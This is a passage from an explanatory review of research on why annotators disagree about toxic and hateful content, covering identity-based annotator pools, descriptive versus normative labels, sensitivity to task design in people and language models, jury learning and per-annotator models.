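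The average differences were small. The LGBTQ pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were about 1.05 times the control pool's, and the African American pool did not differ significantly from the control pool. The differences were larger for threats, where the odds were about 1.2 times the control pool's in the LGBTQ pool and 1.4 times in the African American pool. On insults, the African American pool was slightly more lenient than the control pool.

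An odds ratio of 1.05 is far below the 1.64 that Kumar and colleagues found for LGBTQ+ people. The studies used different comments, but the selection of annotators probably also contributed to the gap. Goyal's annotators took a 50-question test, with the right answer explained after each mistake, and the recruiter kept the highest scorers. The test left out ambiguous examples about the two groups, but it still trained everyone in one definition of toxicity and excluded people who did not accept it. Kumar's participants used their own ideas of what "toxic" meant. Such screening makes labels more consistent, but it may also remove some of the differences that a study of identity is meant to detect.

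A small average difference between pools can hide large differences on individual comments that cancel out. On about 12% of comments, each specialised pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. All five control raters found a remark that a suspect was "not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist" toxic, while none of the African American raters did, presumably because they read it as mockery of racism. Four of the five control raters also found "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but no LGBTQ rater did. It is hard to see what value would lead anyone to object to that sentence, so the control raters may have misread it or imagined a hostile conversation around it.

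Some gaps of this size would occur by chance. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between the averages of two random groups of five has a standard deviation of √(1/5 + 1/5), or 0.63. The averages would then differ by at least a point more than one time in ten. Ratings of most comments probably vary less than that, so chance is unlikely to explain all the gaps. Measuring how many it does explain would have required a second control pool.

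Goyal and colleagues also trained one model on each pool's labels and tested all three models on existing datasets. The results below are AUCs, the probability that a model scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one.

| Test set | Control model | LGBTQ model | African American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech detectors | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
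| Civil Comments, the source of the news-site comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The LGBTQ model performed best on two test sets and worst on the third, Civil Comments. Crowd workers who were not selected by identity labeled Civil Comments, so the low score there may reflect a different standard rather than a worse model. Some comments received very different scores from different models. A comment in support of gay marriage scored 0.52 with the control model and 0.12 with the LGBTQ model. A comment quoting homicide figures by race scored 0.18 with the control model and 0.39 with the African American model.

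Each model's strengths were also narrow. The African American model was better than the control model at not flagging harmless comments containing "muslim", but worse with those containing "gay" and "queer". Members of one minority do not necessarily know how another minority talks. None of the three test sets used labels from the pools, so the results do not show whether each model had learned its pool's view.

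### How little a group predicts about its members

A real difference between group averages can be of little use for predicting one person's label. Suppose that 30% of people outside a group would call a comment toxic, and that members' odds of doing so are 1.64 times as high. The odds outside the group are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.64 gives 0.70, which corresponds to 41% of members. Because both shares are below half, "not toxic" is the best guess for any one person's label, whichever group that person belongs to.

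The same arithmetic makes small panels unreliable. If a platform asks three random members of this group and takes the majority label, the panel will call the comment toxic about 37% of the time and harmless the rest, so the view attributed to the group would depend on which three people were asked.

Kumar and colleagues measured how much group membership helps in choosing the Perspective threshold that best separates comments people want to see from comments they do not. A single threshold for everyone was right 37% of the time. Setting thresholds by age raised accuracy to 44%, but setting them by politics or LGBTQ+ identity did not raise it, and setting them by race lowered it slightly. Individual thresholds averaged 68% accuracy, which the researchers report as an 86% improvement.

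The 86% figure makes personal thresholds look better than they are. The common threshold had a precision of 35%, so about two in three of its flags were wrong, and a system that flagged nothing would have been more accurate. The researchers also seem to have chosen each person's threshold using the same 20 comments on which they measured its accuracy. A threshold chosen that way will partly fit random variation in the person's answers. For people who rejected no comments, they set the threshold at its maximum, which makes success nearly automatic. The weak results for groups are more credible, because each group's threshold had to fit thousands of ratings. They do not rule out larger differences on particular topics, since a single threshold can only make a group stricter or more lenient on every topic at once.

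The disagreement within groups is clearest in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. Its 21 annotators judged posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed: the n-word, the b-word and the f-word, here a slur against gay men. Six to nine annotators labelled the 100 posts for each slur. They said whether the use was derogatory, whether it was reclaimed, and whether they would want a moderation model to report it as hate speech, first assuming that the author belonged to the group and then that the author did not.

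Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for missing answers, did not exceed 0.33 on any question. It ranged from 0.05 to 0.18 on whether and how a use was reclaimed. Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest why agreement was low. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word, which they saw as a word for cisgender gay men to reclaim. Others said they grew up in different countries, where the words had different histories.

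Not all of this disagreement is about values. The annotators had no training and saw each post in isolation. Some posts used the b-word for an actual dog or the f-word for cigarettes. Two annotators gave opposite labels to a post about wanting a "lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense.

Alpha can also be low when annotators agree, if nearly all of them give the same answer. If 95% of answers are "report", two annotators will agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so 90% actual agreement gives an alpha slightly below zero. This may have happened with posts containing the n-word. When annotators assumed that the author of a post was not Black, alpha was −0.06, but the share who wanted the post reported differed from Perspective's score by only 0.14 on average, and Perspective scored all these posts at 0.40 or higher. Annotators probably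 agreed that most of the posts should be reported. When they assumed that the author was Black, the average difference rose to 0.42, because they tolerated many posts that Perspective scored as attacks.

The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through networks for people who work in AI, so it cannot establish how common each attitude is among Black, LGBTQ+ or female users. The differing attitudes still make "the community's view" of a reclaimed slur a doubtful basis for a rule. Developers can still recruit annotators from these groups, but they should report how many took each position and not present the majority's label as the group's view.

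### Where offensive ends and hateful begins

Annotators can also agree that a post is bad but disagree about how bad it is. HateXplain is a public dataset of 20,148 posts, each of which three crowd workers labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The workers were not unanimous on 950 posts in the test set, and on 405 of those (42.6%) they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports the 42.6% as a share of all disagreement in the dataset, but it covers only the test set.

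On the other 57.4%, at least one worker thought the post was normal. Which group of posts matters more depends on the sanctions. If a platform removes offensive and hateful posts alike, the 405 boundary posts don't matter, and the disputes that do are in the other 545. If it mutes people for offensive posts and bans them for hateful ones, whether someone keeps an account depends on which side of the boundary their post falls.

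The researchers argue that the workers had different thresholds for hate. They point out that disagreement was most common on posts with the majority label "offensive", at 68%, compared with 51% for hateful posts and 36% for normal ones. But careless labelling would produce a similar pattern, because "offensive" is the middle category and a worker can mislabel an offensive post as either hateful or normal.

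Their better evidence comes from the words that workers highlighted to justify their labels. For each pair of workers who disagreed on a boundary post, the researchers divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number highlighted by at least one of them. The result was at least 0.3 for 73% of pairs, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. Average overlap was about the same for pairs who agreed on the label. Most pairs who disagreed had therefore noticed the same part of the post. This counts against misreading as the reason they disagreed, but a careless worker would also highlight an obvious slur and then choose a label without much thought. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three labels per post are too few to separate different thresholds from noise.

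A model trained on the majority labels was right on 80% of the unanimous posts and 58% of the contested ones. The 58% is best compared with 67%, which is how often a worker picked at random from the three agrees with the majority when the vote is two to one. The model's confidence is more worrying. On the contested posts it got wrong, it gave its answer an average probability of 71%. A company that relied on that confidence to decide which posts need human review would miss many contested cases.

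### Telling the causes apart

*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) collected Reddit threads in six languages and had three people annotate each comment with the preceding conversation in view. Even with that context, annotators showed moderate agreement at best on whether a comment was potentially toxic, with a kappa of 0.35 in English and a range of 0.32 to 0.60 across the languages.

For 47 English comments, the three annotators then compared answers, corrected their own mistakes and sorted the remaining differences by cause. One question was what kind of claim the comment made, for example about a person's behaviour or about their nature. On this question, all three had given the same answer for 38% of comments. Errors explained the differences on another 11%. On 23%, the answers differed but were all correct, because the comment made more than one claim. On 15%, the annotators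 read the comment differently but considered all the readings defensible. On the remaining 13%, at least part of the disagreement fitted none of these causes.

The defensible differences could matter a great deal in moderation. For instance, annotators disagreed on whether one comment attacked Israel or its supporters, and many rules permit criticism of a state but protect people from attack. However, Schouten and colleagues analysed only comments that all three annotators already considered toxic, so the results do not explain disagreements about whether a comment is toxic. The annotators also judged their own work, so they may have been reluctant to call an answer a mistake rather than defensible.

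In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to work out each annotator's private rules from the labels alone. In their data, 123 people had each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations as safe or unsafe. A language model marked which features each conversation contained, such as a user asking for advice or the chatbot changing the subject. For each annotator, the researchers then fitted short rules of the form "unsafe if A and B are present, or if C is", and compared them with rules fitted to experts' labels. In a trial with two artificial annotators, one told to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe, the method recovered the difference.

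Some human annotators marked conversations as unsafe because the user had behaved badly, although their task was to judge only the chatbot. The researchers classify this as a misunderstanding. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark, which the researchers attribute to an unclear policy. Where age or other demographic groups followed different rules, the researchers attribute the disagreement to different values. In one example, a chatbot answered a flat-earth believer with friendly talk about Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, following a rule that distinguished them from older annotators.

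The fitted rules describe what people object to, but the researchers supplied the reasons. Someone who marks a conversation as unsafe because of an abusive user may have missed the instruction to judge only the chatbot, or may have understood it and disagreed. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explain why people disagree, and they warn against using group rules to predict individual decisions. They also note that unclear policy and differing values overlap, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

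To get better evidence on causes, researchers need to plan before labeling starts. To measure carelessness, they can give annotators the same messages again some weeks later and count how often their labels change. Entry tests and attention checks remove the worst annotators but don't measure the noise in everyone else's labels. To measure the effect of missing context, researchers can show the context to a random half of the annotators, much as the 2019 dialect experiment gave some workers information that others lacked.

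Differences in values are harder to isolate. They should make the same people disagree in the same direction across many messages, and those disagreements should correlate with attitudes measured separately, preferably beforehand. The study in which 641 people all rated the same 15 posts comes closest to this design. Carelessness cannot explain the correlation of −0.57 between their ratings and racist beliefs, but ambiguity might explain part of it, because people with those beliefs may also define "racist" more narrowly. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign annotators different questions, such as descriptive ones (is this feature present?) or normative ones (does this break the rule?), and see how much of the disagreement remains.

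## Experiments on how the question changes the verdict

A forum that bans obscene language can ask annotators whether a comment contains obscene language or whether it breaks the forum's rule. The first question produces a descriptive label, which records whether a feature is present, and the developer infers violations from it. The second produces a normative label, which records whether a stated rule has been broken. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that the two labels often differ even when the rule forbids exactly that feature, and that people find fewer violations when asked about the rule.

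### Four rules, two questions

The researchers wrote a rule for each of four settings. Each rule listed three features, and any one of them was enough for a violation.

| Setting | Features that break the rule | Extra violations with descriptive labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dress code | High skin exposure; text or images on clothes; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
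| Dogs in apartments | Large; badly groomed; aggressive-looking | 15 to 20 points |
| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, gender, religion and similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

Each of the four settings had 2,000 items. Three settings used photos, and the fourth used comments from Civil Comments. In the descriptive condition, annotators said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if an annotator said yes to any of them. In the normative condition, other annotators read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition.

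The researchers also tested whether each item's two sets of 20 answers differed significantly. They did for 37.8% of items in the meal setting, but only 3.5% of comments. At the significance level they used, up to 5% of items would show a significant difference by chance even if the question had no effect, so the figure for comments is not evidence that any particular comment was affected. But the test also misses many real differences. If 10 of 20 people found a violation in one condition, the number in the other would have to fall to about 3 for the difference to be significant.

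For meals, the differences were concentrated on contentious items, those on which at least 20% of the descriptive labels disagreed with the rest. Up to 63% of these items showed a significant difference. Among comments, the pattern was reversed, with significant differences on 4.9% of uncontentious ones, so the share among contentious ones must have been below 3.5%.

The best evidence of an effect on comments is therefore the average gap, which was statistically significant across the 2,000 comments. The size of that gap is uncertain, however. Only about 260 people worked in each condition, labelling about 150 comments each on average, and a few strict annotators who labelled far more could have shifted the average. The researchers also recruited for one condition after the other instead of assigning people at random. The gap ran in the same direction in all four settings, so it is unlikely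 to be an accident of who signed up.

The gap would probably be smaller on a real forum, because the researchers picked items that arguably had at least one forbidden feature, and most ordinary comments have none.

### Whether missing context explains the gap

People who read a dress code know that the clothes are for an office or school, so they may judge "high skin exposure" differently from people who see only a photo. To test this, the researchers added a third condition, identical to the descriptive one except that it explained the purpose of the questions. Annotators learned, for example, that the clothes were for an office or school, or that the aim was to find out whether a comment was "respectful".

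The gap remained in all four settings. For meals and dogs, the added context made no significant difference to the descriptive labels. For comments, the context increased the share of items whose descriptive and normative labels differed significantly, from about 4% to 10%. Perhaps the word "respectful" made people look for disrespect, which the rule did not mention. If so, a developer who adds a sentence about a platform's values could make descriptive labels less faithful to its rules.

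This condition tested only one kind of context. Nobody saw the conversation around a comment or knew who had written it, and a moderator would usually need that information to recognise a joke between friends.

### Leniency, holistic judgment or the word "or"

The team "didn't explicitly test why this happens", Balagopalan says in Zewe's *Study*, an MIT News article, but they did rule out some simple explanations. Asking whether an item complied with the rule rather than violated it made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the verdict instead of after it. Both checks used only part of the data, so they could have missed small effects. Vague features cannot explain the gap by themselves either, because a word such as "large" was equally vague in both conditions.

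One remaining explanation is leniency. Calling a comment obscene only describes it, but saying that it breaks a rule may get somebody into trouble, so annotators also face the trade-off between wrongful sanctions and missed violations. If they consider a wrongful accusation twice as bad as a missed violation, they will want to be at least 67% sure before saying that a comment breaks the rule. Someone who is 60% sure that a comment is obscene would then answer yes to the descriptive question and no to the normative one.

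The results by setting fit this explanation poorly. Leniency towards people should produce the largest gaps when the rule concerns what a person wears or writes, but the gaps were smallest there. The gap was large for school meals, where no one except perhaps the cook could be blamed. The settings also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence against leniency. A better test would tell some annotators that a violation leads to a warning and others that it leads to a ban.

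People may instead judge the item as a whole. A meal might have slightly too much sugar and a few fries but still seem acceptable for a school. Balagopalan and colleagues favour a version of this view and argue that normative judgment does not divide neatly into finding facts and applying a rule to them.

The third explanation is that the researchers joined three answers with "or", so one mistaken yes was enough to produce a violation. If an annotator has a 10% chance of wrongly saying yes to each question, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, compared with 10% for a single verdict with the same error rate.

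People reported 11 of the 12 features more often in the descriptive condition. If the arithmetic explanation fully explained the difference, they would have reported each feature equally often in both conditions. This counts against the explanation but does not refute it, because people in the normative condition marked features as reasons for a verdict they had just given, and someone who had said "no violation" could hardly then call the comment obscene. Testing a rule with only one forbidden feature would settle the matter, since there would be nothing to combine.

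In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether answers written by other models were faithful to their source texts, and compared its verdicts with human labels. The judge accepted 81% of the answers that people considered faithful when it had no checks, 75% when it read ten checks as a single paragraph, and 41% when an answer had to pass each of the same ten checks separately. Most of the extra strictness therefore came from combining the results of separate checks.

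On a second task, grading security reports, the format made almost no difference. Hand-written checks passed 96% of correct reports when presented as a list and 98% when presented as a paragraph. The format probably matters only when many items are borderline on some check. Neither task involved moderation, and the result does not establish why people behave as they do, but it shows that a large gap can arise when no person is being judged. It also suggests a simple remedy, which is to allow one failed check. When the researchers did this with a model-written list, the share of correct reports accepted rose from 6% to 69%.

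### What a model learns from each kind of label

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on either descriptive or normative labels and tested them against normative labels. In every setting, models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly found violations more often. Accuracy fell about as much as it did from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or from discarding at least half the data. On comments, switching from descriptive to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%. Results for comments varied a lot between training runs, and the gain was not statistically significant in every comparison.

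A small gap between labels can grow in training. In a preliminary analysis of comments that mention men or women, the model trained on descriptive labels found violations about 14 percentage points more often than the other model, although the labels differed by less than 8 points on average across all comments. One likely reason is that a classifier has to give a single answer. If 45% of people find a violation under one question and 55% under the other, the labels differ by 10 points, but a model that follows the majority will find no violation under the first question and a violation under the second.

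The test favours normative labels by design, because they also served as the answer key. Balagopalan and colleagues justify this by saying that the aim is to reproduce human judgment of violations. That is reasonable if a platform wants software to decide as its moderators would. But suppose most people agree that a comment is obscene and yet say it does not break a rule against obscenity. Either they are failing to apply the rule, or the rule forbids more than they think it should. Neither kind of label shows which is true. A platform could collect both kinds for a sample of messages and have the people who wrote the rule examine the messages where the labels differ.

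Hadfield, a member of the team, describes cost as an obstacle in *Can AI be better trained?*, saying that developers will have to pay for normative labels, probably separately for each application. The labelling itself was cheap in this experiment, at $5,616 for the comments, or under five cents each time an annotator judged one. Most of the expense probably comes from writing a rule precise enough to apply, choosing suitable annotators and starting again when the rule changes. Developers are tempted to rely on descriptive labels, such as "contains a threat", because they can be reused under many rules.

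### Guidelines that invite a view and guidelines that impose one

Even when every annotator gets the same question, the guidelines must make clear whether annotators should give their own opinion. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish guidelines that encourage annotators to use their own judgment from guidelines that tell them to apply one specified belief. They call the first kind "descriptive" because it describes what annotators believe, which is different from asking whether a feature is present.

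Suppose 20 annotators are asked whether they personally find "uninstall, you're trash" hateful, and eight say yes. That 40% figure is useful to a company that wants to know how players feel. If the guidelines instead define hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, all 20 should answer no, including the eight who find the message hateful, because it mentions no such group. A company that wants to train a model to enforce that definition needs these labels. If the question were whether the message contains an insult, all 20 would probably say yes.

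Many datasets serve neither purpose well because their guidelines define only part of the standard and implicitly leave the rest to annotators. Perspective's definition of toxicity has this problem, since annotators must decide what counts as "rude" or "unreasonable".

Röttger and colleagues tested the distinction on 200 tweets that earlier annotators had disagreed about. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20. The first group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second with only a one-sentence definition. Pairs of annotators agreed on 74% of tweets in the first group, 94% in the second and 73% in the third. The corresponding kappas were 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15.

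People can therefore apply a detailed standard consistently, whether or not they share it. They may still have disagreed about hate, since the guidelines told them to set their own feelings aside. High agreement also doesn't show that the standard was a good one, because an unfair rule can be just as easy to apply. The third group, which had only a one-sentence definition, agreed no more than the people who gave their personal opinions. This result matters more for games and forums, whose rules are often about that short. Detail may help models as well. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports less over-flagging with detailed rules than with bare category descriptions.

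Balagopalan and colleagues argue that even the detailed guidelines produced descriptive labels, because annotators decided whether a tweet was hate speech, not whether it violated a policy. These two questions seem nearly the same when the policy consists of the criteria for hate speech. Comparing the two wordings under the same guidelines would show whether mentioning a violation is enough to make people more lenient.

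### Layout, and language models as annotators

Answers can also change when the definitions stay the same. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts of one task, in which they labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. When both questions were on one screen, people labelled 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. The figure was 33.5% when they labelled all their tweets for hate speech before labelling them for offensive language. That difference of almost 7 points is close to the largest average gap that Balagopalan and colleagues could have found for comments. Their two conditions also had different layouts, so layout, rather than the distinction between facts and norms, may explain some of the gap for comments.

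Language models now do much of this labelling, but there appears to be no direct replication of the 2023 experiment with them. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports a similar study, in which models' judgments about whether somebody had broken a rule depended on both the rule's wording and its purpose, as people's judgments do. Changes to the prompt and the answer scale also affected the results, but this pattern remained. A model given a written policy may therefore excuse a message that violates a rule as written but does no harm, even when the platform wants literal enforcement.

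Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models, using twelve task designs and the same definitions throughout. When a model repeated the task under the same design, its labels agreed closely (median kappa 0.91). When the design changed, the median fell to 0.76. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53%, depending on the model and design. Most of the largest differences came from the choice of model, but even with the model held constant, changes in design moved the hate-speech share 1.9 times as much as they had for people. That ratio is approximate because the designs for people and models were not identical.

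Some changes that would look harmless to a developer still shifted the models' verdicts. Showing a model six tweets at a time instead of one lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 points on average. Asking it to state its confidence raised that share by 2.3 points. Asking about hate speech and offensive language together lowered the share that people labelled offensive by 6 points but raised the models' share by 2.7 points. A platform that tests a question on human annotators therefore cannot assume that a model will respond the same way.

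## Models that predict different people's judgments instead of a majority vote

Some annotators will disagree however carefully a platform words its question, and a developer has to turn their answers into something a model can learn. Suppose five people label a comment about an ethnic group. The two who belong to that group call the comment toxic, and the other three call it harmless.

| Method | Output | Decision |
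|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Not toxic | Leave the comment up |
| Average label | 0.4 toxic | Leave it up at a threshold of 0.5, hide it at 0.3 |
| Panel of twelve, with eight seats for the targeted group | 8 of 12 (67%) say toxic | Hide the comment |

The last row assumes that each panel member answers like the annotators from the same side of the split. The annotators' judgments are the same in every row. Majority vote removes the two dissenters' judgments before training. The average shows that somebody dissented, but not who. The panel makes it explicit whose opinion counts, but on these assumptions seven seats for the targeted group are enough to hide the comment and five are not, so whoever assigns the seats determines whether the comment is hidden.

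### How jury learning works

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that lets an operator choose such a panel. They trained it on 107,620 comments that the 17,280 people in Kumar and colleagues' survey had rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).

The system first predicts how each of those people would rate a new comment, much as a film service predicts what a viewer will like. It uses the comment's text, the groups the person belongs to, and an identifier for the person, which lets it learn how that person differs from others in the same groups. Unlike a film that other viewers have already rated, a new comment has no ratings, so a language model has to relate it to similar comments that the person has rated.

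The operator then sets the jury's composition by giving each of twelve seats a description, such as "Black woman" or "conservative". The composition can vary by subject, for example with six seats reserved for women when a post contains the hashtag #metoo. For each seat, the system randomly picks someone from the dataset who fits the description. It averages the twelve predicted ratings, repeats the process 100 times with different people, and takes the median of the 100 averages. An unusual jury or a few bad predictions therefore have little effect. The operator can also see what share of the juries reached the same verdict, and the smallest change in composition that would reverse it.

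The system still needs a rule for turning an average rating into a verdict. In the researchers' tests, an average of 1, or "slightly toxic", was enough to classify a comment as toxic. If three jurors give a comment a 4 and nine give it a 0, the average is exactly 1, so a quarter of the jury can decide the verdict if they feel strongly, even though they would lose a yes-or-no vote by nine to three.

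### What changed when moderators chose the juries

On 5,000 new comments, the system's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. A conventional model, which makes one prediction for everybody, was off by 0.90. A version given people's groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so group information produced less than a third of the improvement. This fits the annotation studies, in which demographics predicted ratings only weakly. The system's error also varied less between groups. The conventional model's error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, while the new system's errors were 0.65 and 0.62.

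These results are for new comments rated by people whose other ratings the system already had. For a forum member with no ratings in the system, 0.81 is probably a better guide than 0.61.

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators, most of them from the chat platform Discord, to look at sample comments and compose a jury for an imaginary social network. The researchers could analyse 16 of the juries. Compared with the original annotators, who were 74% White, these juries gave non-White people 2.9 times as much representation and non-binary people 31.5 times as much. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted.

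On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the conventional model's decisions. The reversals involved more contested comments, on which two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the other comments.

The 13.6% combines the effect of jury composition with the effect of replacing one model with another. To separate them, the researchers would have needed to test a jury with the same make-up as the original annotators, which would also have reversed some decisions. The reversals were not necessarily improvements, since no community judged which decisions it preferred.

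The moderators could choose jurors only by race, gender and politics, not by religiosity, which had made the largest difference in the survey that supplied the ratings. The attributes moderators care about when choosing a fair jury may therefore not be the ones that change its verdicts.

### Separating noise from stable disagreement

A panel should not give weight to annotators' lapses in attention. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much disagreement would remain if each annotator gave their usual answer. This is the answer they would choose most often if they judged the same comment many times without remembering it.

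They used a toxicity dataset from Jigsaw in which annotators had labelled the same comment twice in about 100,000 cases. Suppose an annotator departs from their usual answer with probability p, independently each time. Their two answers will differ if they depart from it exactly once, so the rate of self-contradiction is

r = 2p(1 − p)

and therefore

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

On comments with roughly a 6-to-4 split, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a p of about 0.176. The next step is to correct the split itself. If s is the share of people whose usual answer is "toxic", the observed share includes those who gave that answer and those who usually say "harmless" but slipped:

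observed share = s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p

Solving for s gives (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p). For a comment that 60% of annotators called toxic, this is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 65%. Removing the noise changes a 60–40 split to about 65–35, so most of the disagreement remains. The five-person example has the same proportions, so noise of this size would explain little of its dissent.

Gordon and colleagues then tested models against each person's usual answer rather than the majority label. A model that predicted the majority label perfectly would find only 49% of the individual "toxic" judgments, because the rest came from people who were outvoted. The perfect model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks toxic comments above harmless ones, fell from 1 to 0.73. For a real model with a popular design, AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.73 and recall from 83% to 50%. On the same test for image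 recognition, where people mostly agree, a perfect majority predictor was still 91% accurate.

They describe the perfect model's results as the highest any classifier could achieve. That is true of accuracy when a model must answer yes or no, but not of AUC. A model that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic would have a higher AUC than one that gives only the majority's answer.

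The noise estimate is also rough. A second method of estimating p, which doesn't need repeated labels, gave the perfect model an AUC of 0.81. In a check on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times, the correction closed only 27% of the gap in accuracy between single labels and usual answers. Annotators who remember their first answer will tend to repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. A stable answer also may not reflect a value, because someone can consistently misunderstand the instructions.

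### One output for each annotator

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, used a simpler way to model annotators separately. Their data were 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labelled for hate speech by 18 people, with at least three people labelling each post. Their model has one shared component that processes the text and 18 small outputs, each trained on one person's labels. For a new post, it predicts all 18 people's labels and combines them by vote.

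The predicted vote matched the real majority label slightly better than a model trained on majority labels did, with an F1 of 59.5% compared with 57.3%. Training 18 separate models reduced F1 to 53.5%, because some annotators had labelled too few posts. Sharing the text-reading component reduces this problem, since every annotator's labels improve that component. Sharing added only about two minutes to a 20-minute training run.

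More usefully, the variance among the predicted labels tracked real disagreement between annotators better than a conventional model's confidence did. If a share h of the predicted labels are "hateful", the variance is h(1 − h), which is 0 when all the labels agree, 0.24 when they split 3 to 2, and 0.25 when they split evenly. The variance averaged 0.05 when the model predicted the majority label correctly and 0.17 when it did not, so a platform could use it to choose posts for human review. A review queue based on variance would still miss some errors, because their variance was low.

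Muhumuza and colleagues later tried the method on HateXplain, with an output for each of 106 annotators. On posts near the boundary between hateful and offensive, the model's average confidence when wrong was 50%, compared with 71% for a model trained on majority labels. But it was less accurate than the majority-label model on all contested posts (55% compared with 58%) and on contested posts with the majority label "offensive" (25% compared with 45%). The researchers conclude that the remedy must come from better annotation, such as a graded scale of harm, rather than from training methods.

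That conclusion is too strong, because the researchers measured accuracy only against the majority label. Correctly predicting dissenters' labels would not have raised a model's score. They also averaged the 106 outputs into one answer, which they acknowledge can hide minority views that the individual outputs have learned. A fairer test would compare each output with the labels of the person it represents.

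Many datasets do not record who gave which label, so they cannot be used to model individual annotators. *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (Xu, Theune and Braun) compares a set of separate models, built to imitate individual annotators, with one model that predicts the overall split. The separate models came closer to the real split on data from eight identifiable annotators, but did worse on tweets whose annotators were anonymous. Developers who want to preserve dissent therefore need to include an anonymous code for each annotator when they publish labels.

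### Predicting the targeted group's view

An operator who composes a jury may not know whom a comment targets. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) describes a system that uses one model to identify the groups a comment may harm. A second model predicts how particular annotators from those groups would rate the comment, using a short description of each person's demographics, online habits and opinions about toxic content. In the five-person example, the system should identify the ethnic group, predict that the two members would object, and flag the comment because they differ from the majority.

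Using the same survey ratings as the jury system, they reduced the error in predicting the targeted group's average rating from 0.76 to 0.59 points. Identifying that group was harder. In 100 comments they checked by hand, the first model listed exactly the right groups for 58% and at least one right group for 81%, so the system would consult none of the right people for about one comment in five. A third of the groups the model missed were racial.

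Demographics alone reduced the average error in predicting individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.79, and questions about experiences and opinions did just as well. Using both reduced it to 0.69. The most useful single question was whether the person considers toxic posts a problem. Together, the answer to that question, the person's race, and which social media they use were as informative as the full set of demographics, so a platform might not need to ask about sexuality or gender identity.

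More than nine in ten distinct sets of answers to the full questionnaire belonged to only one annotator, so the answers identified people almost as well as a name would. Fleisig and colleagues present the questions as an alternative to tracking individuals, but some of the accuracy may come from recognising individuals, and the full questionnaire protects privacy less than it seems to. The three-question version reduces both problems.

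### Matching confidence to disagreement

Newer work tries to make language models state how divided people would be. *STABLEVAL* (2026) summarises research showing that, without special training, language models often fail to reproduce patterns of human disagreement. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to give a label, a reason and a confidence equal to the share of annotators who agree with the label. For the five-person example, the correct label would be "not toxic" and the correct confidence 0.6.

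Training has two stages. In the first, the model imitates examples, learning labels mainly from posts people agree on and reasons mainly from posts they disagree on. In the second, it generates several answers to each post and receives a higher reward the closer its confidence is to the split in people's judgments. It also receives a reward based on how well its reason explains the label and the likely disagreement.

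On a dataset of offensive posts, the better of the two models differed from the annotators' split by an average of 20 percentage points after ordinary training and 16 after the new method. Its accuracy rose from 82% to 84%. Including reasons and confidence in the first stage had already reduced the gap to 17 points, so the more elaborate parts of the method added little on this dataset.

The remaining gap may be mostly sampling noise in the labels, because the dataset has only five annotators per post. If 60% of all potential annotators would call a post offensive, the share in a random group of five will differ from 60% by about 17 points on average. Even a perfect model would therefore appear wrong by about that much on posts that divide annotators. Measuring further progress will require more annotators per post, at least in the test set.

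Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to measure how unusual each possible label would be for a new message. It then gives each message a set of labels that includes the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. If the set contains both "toxic" and "not toxic", the system can send the message to a person.

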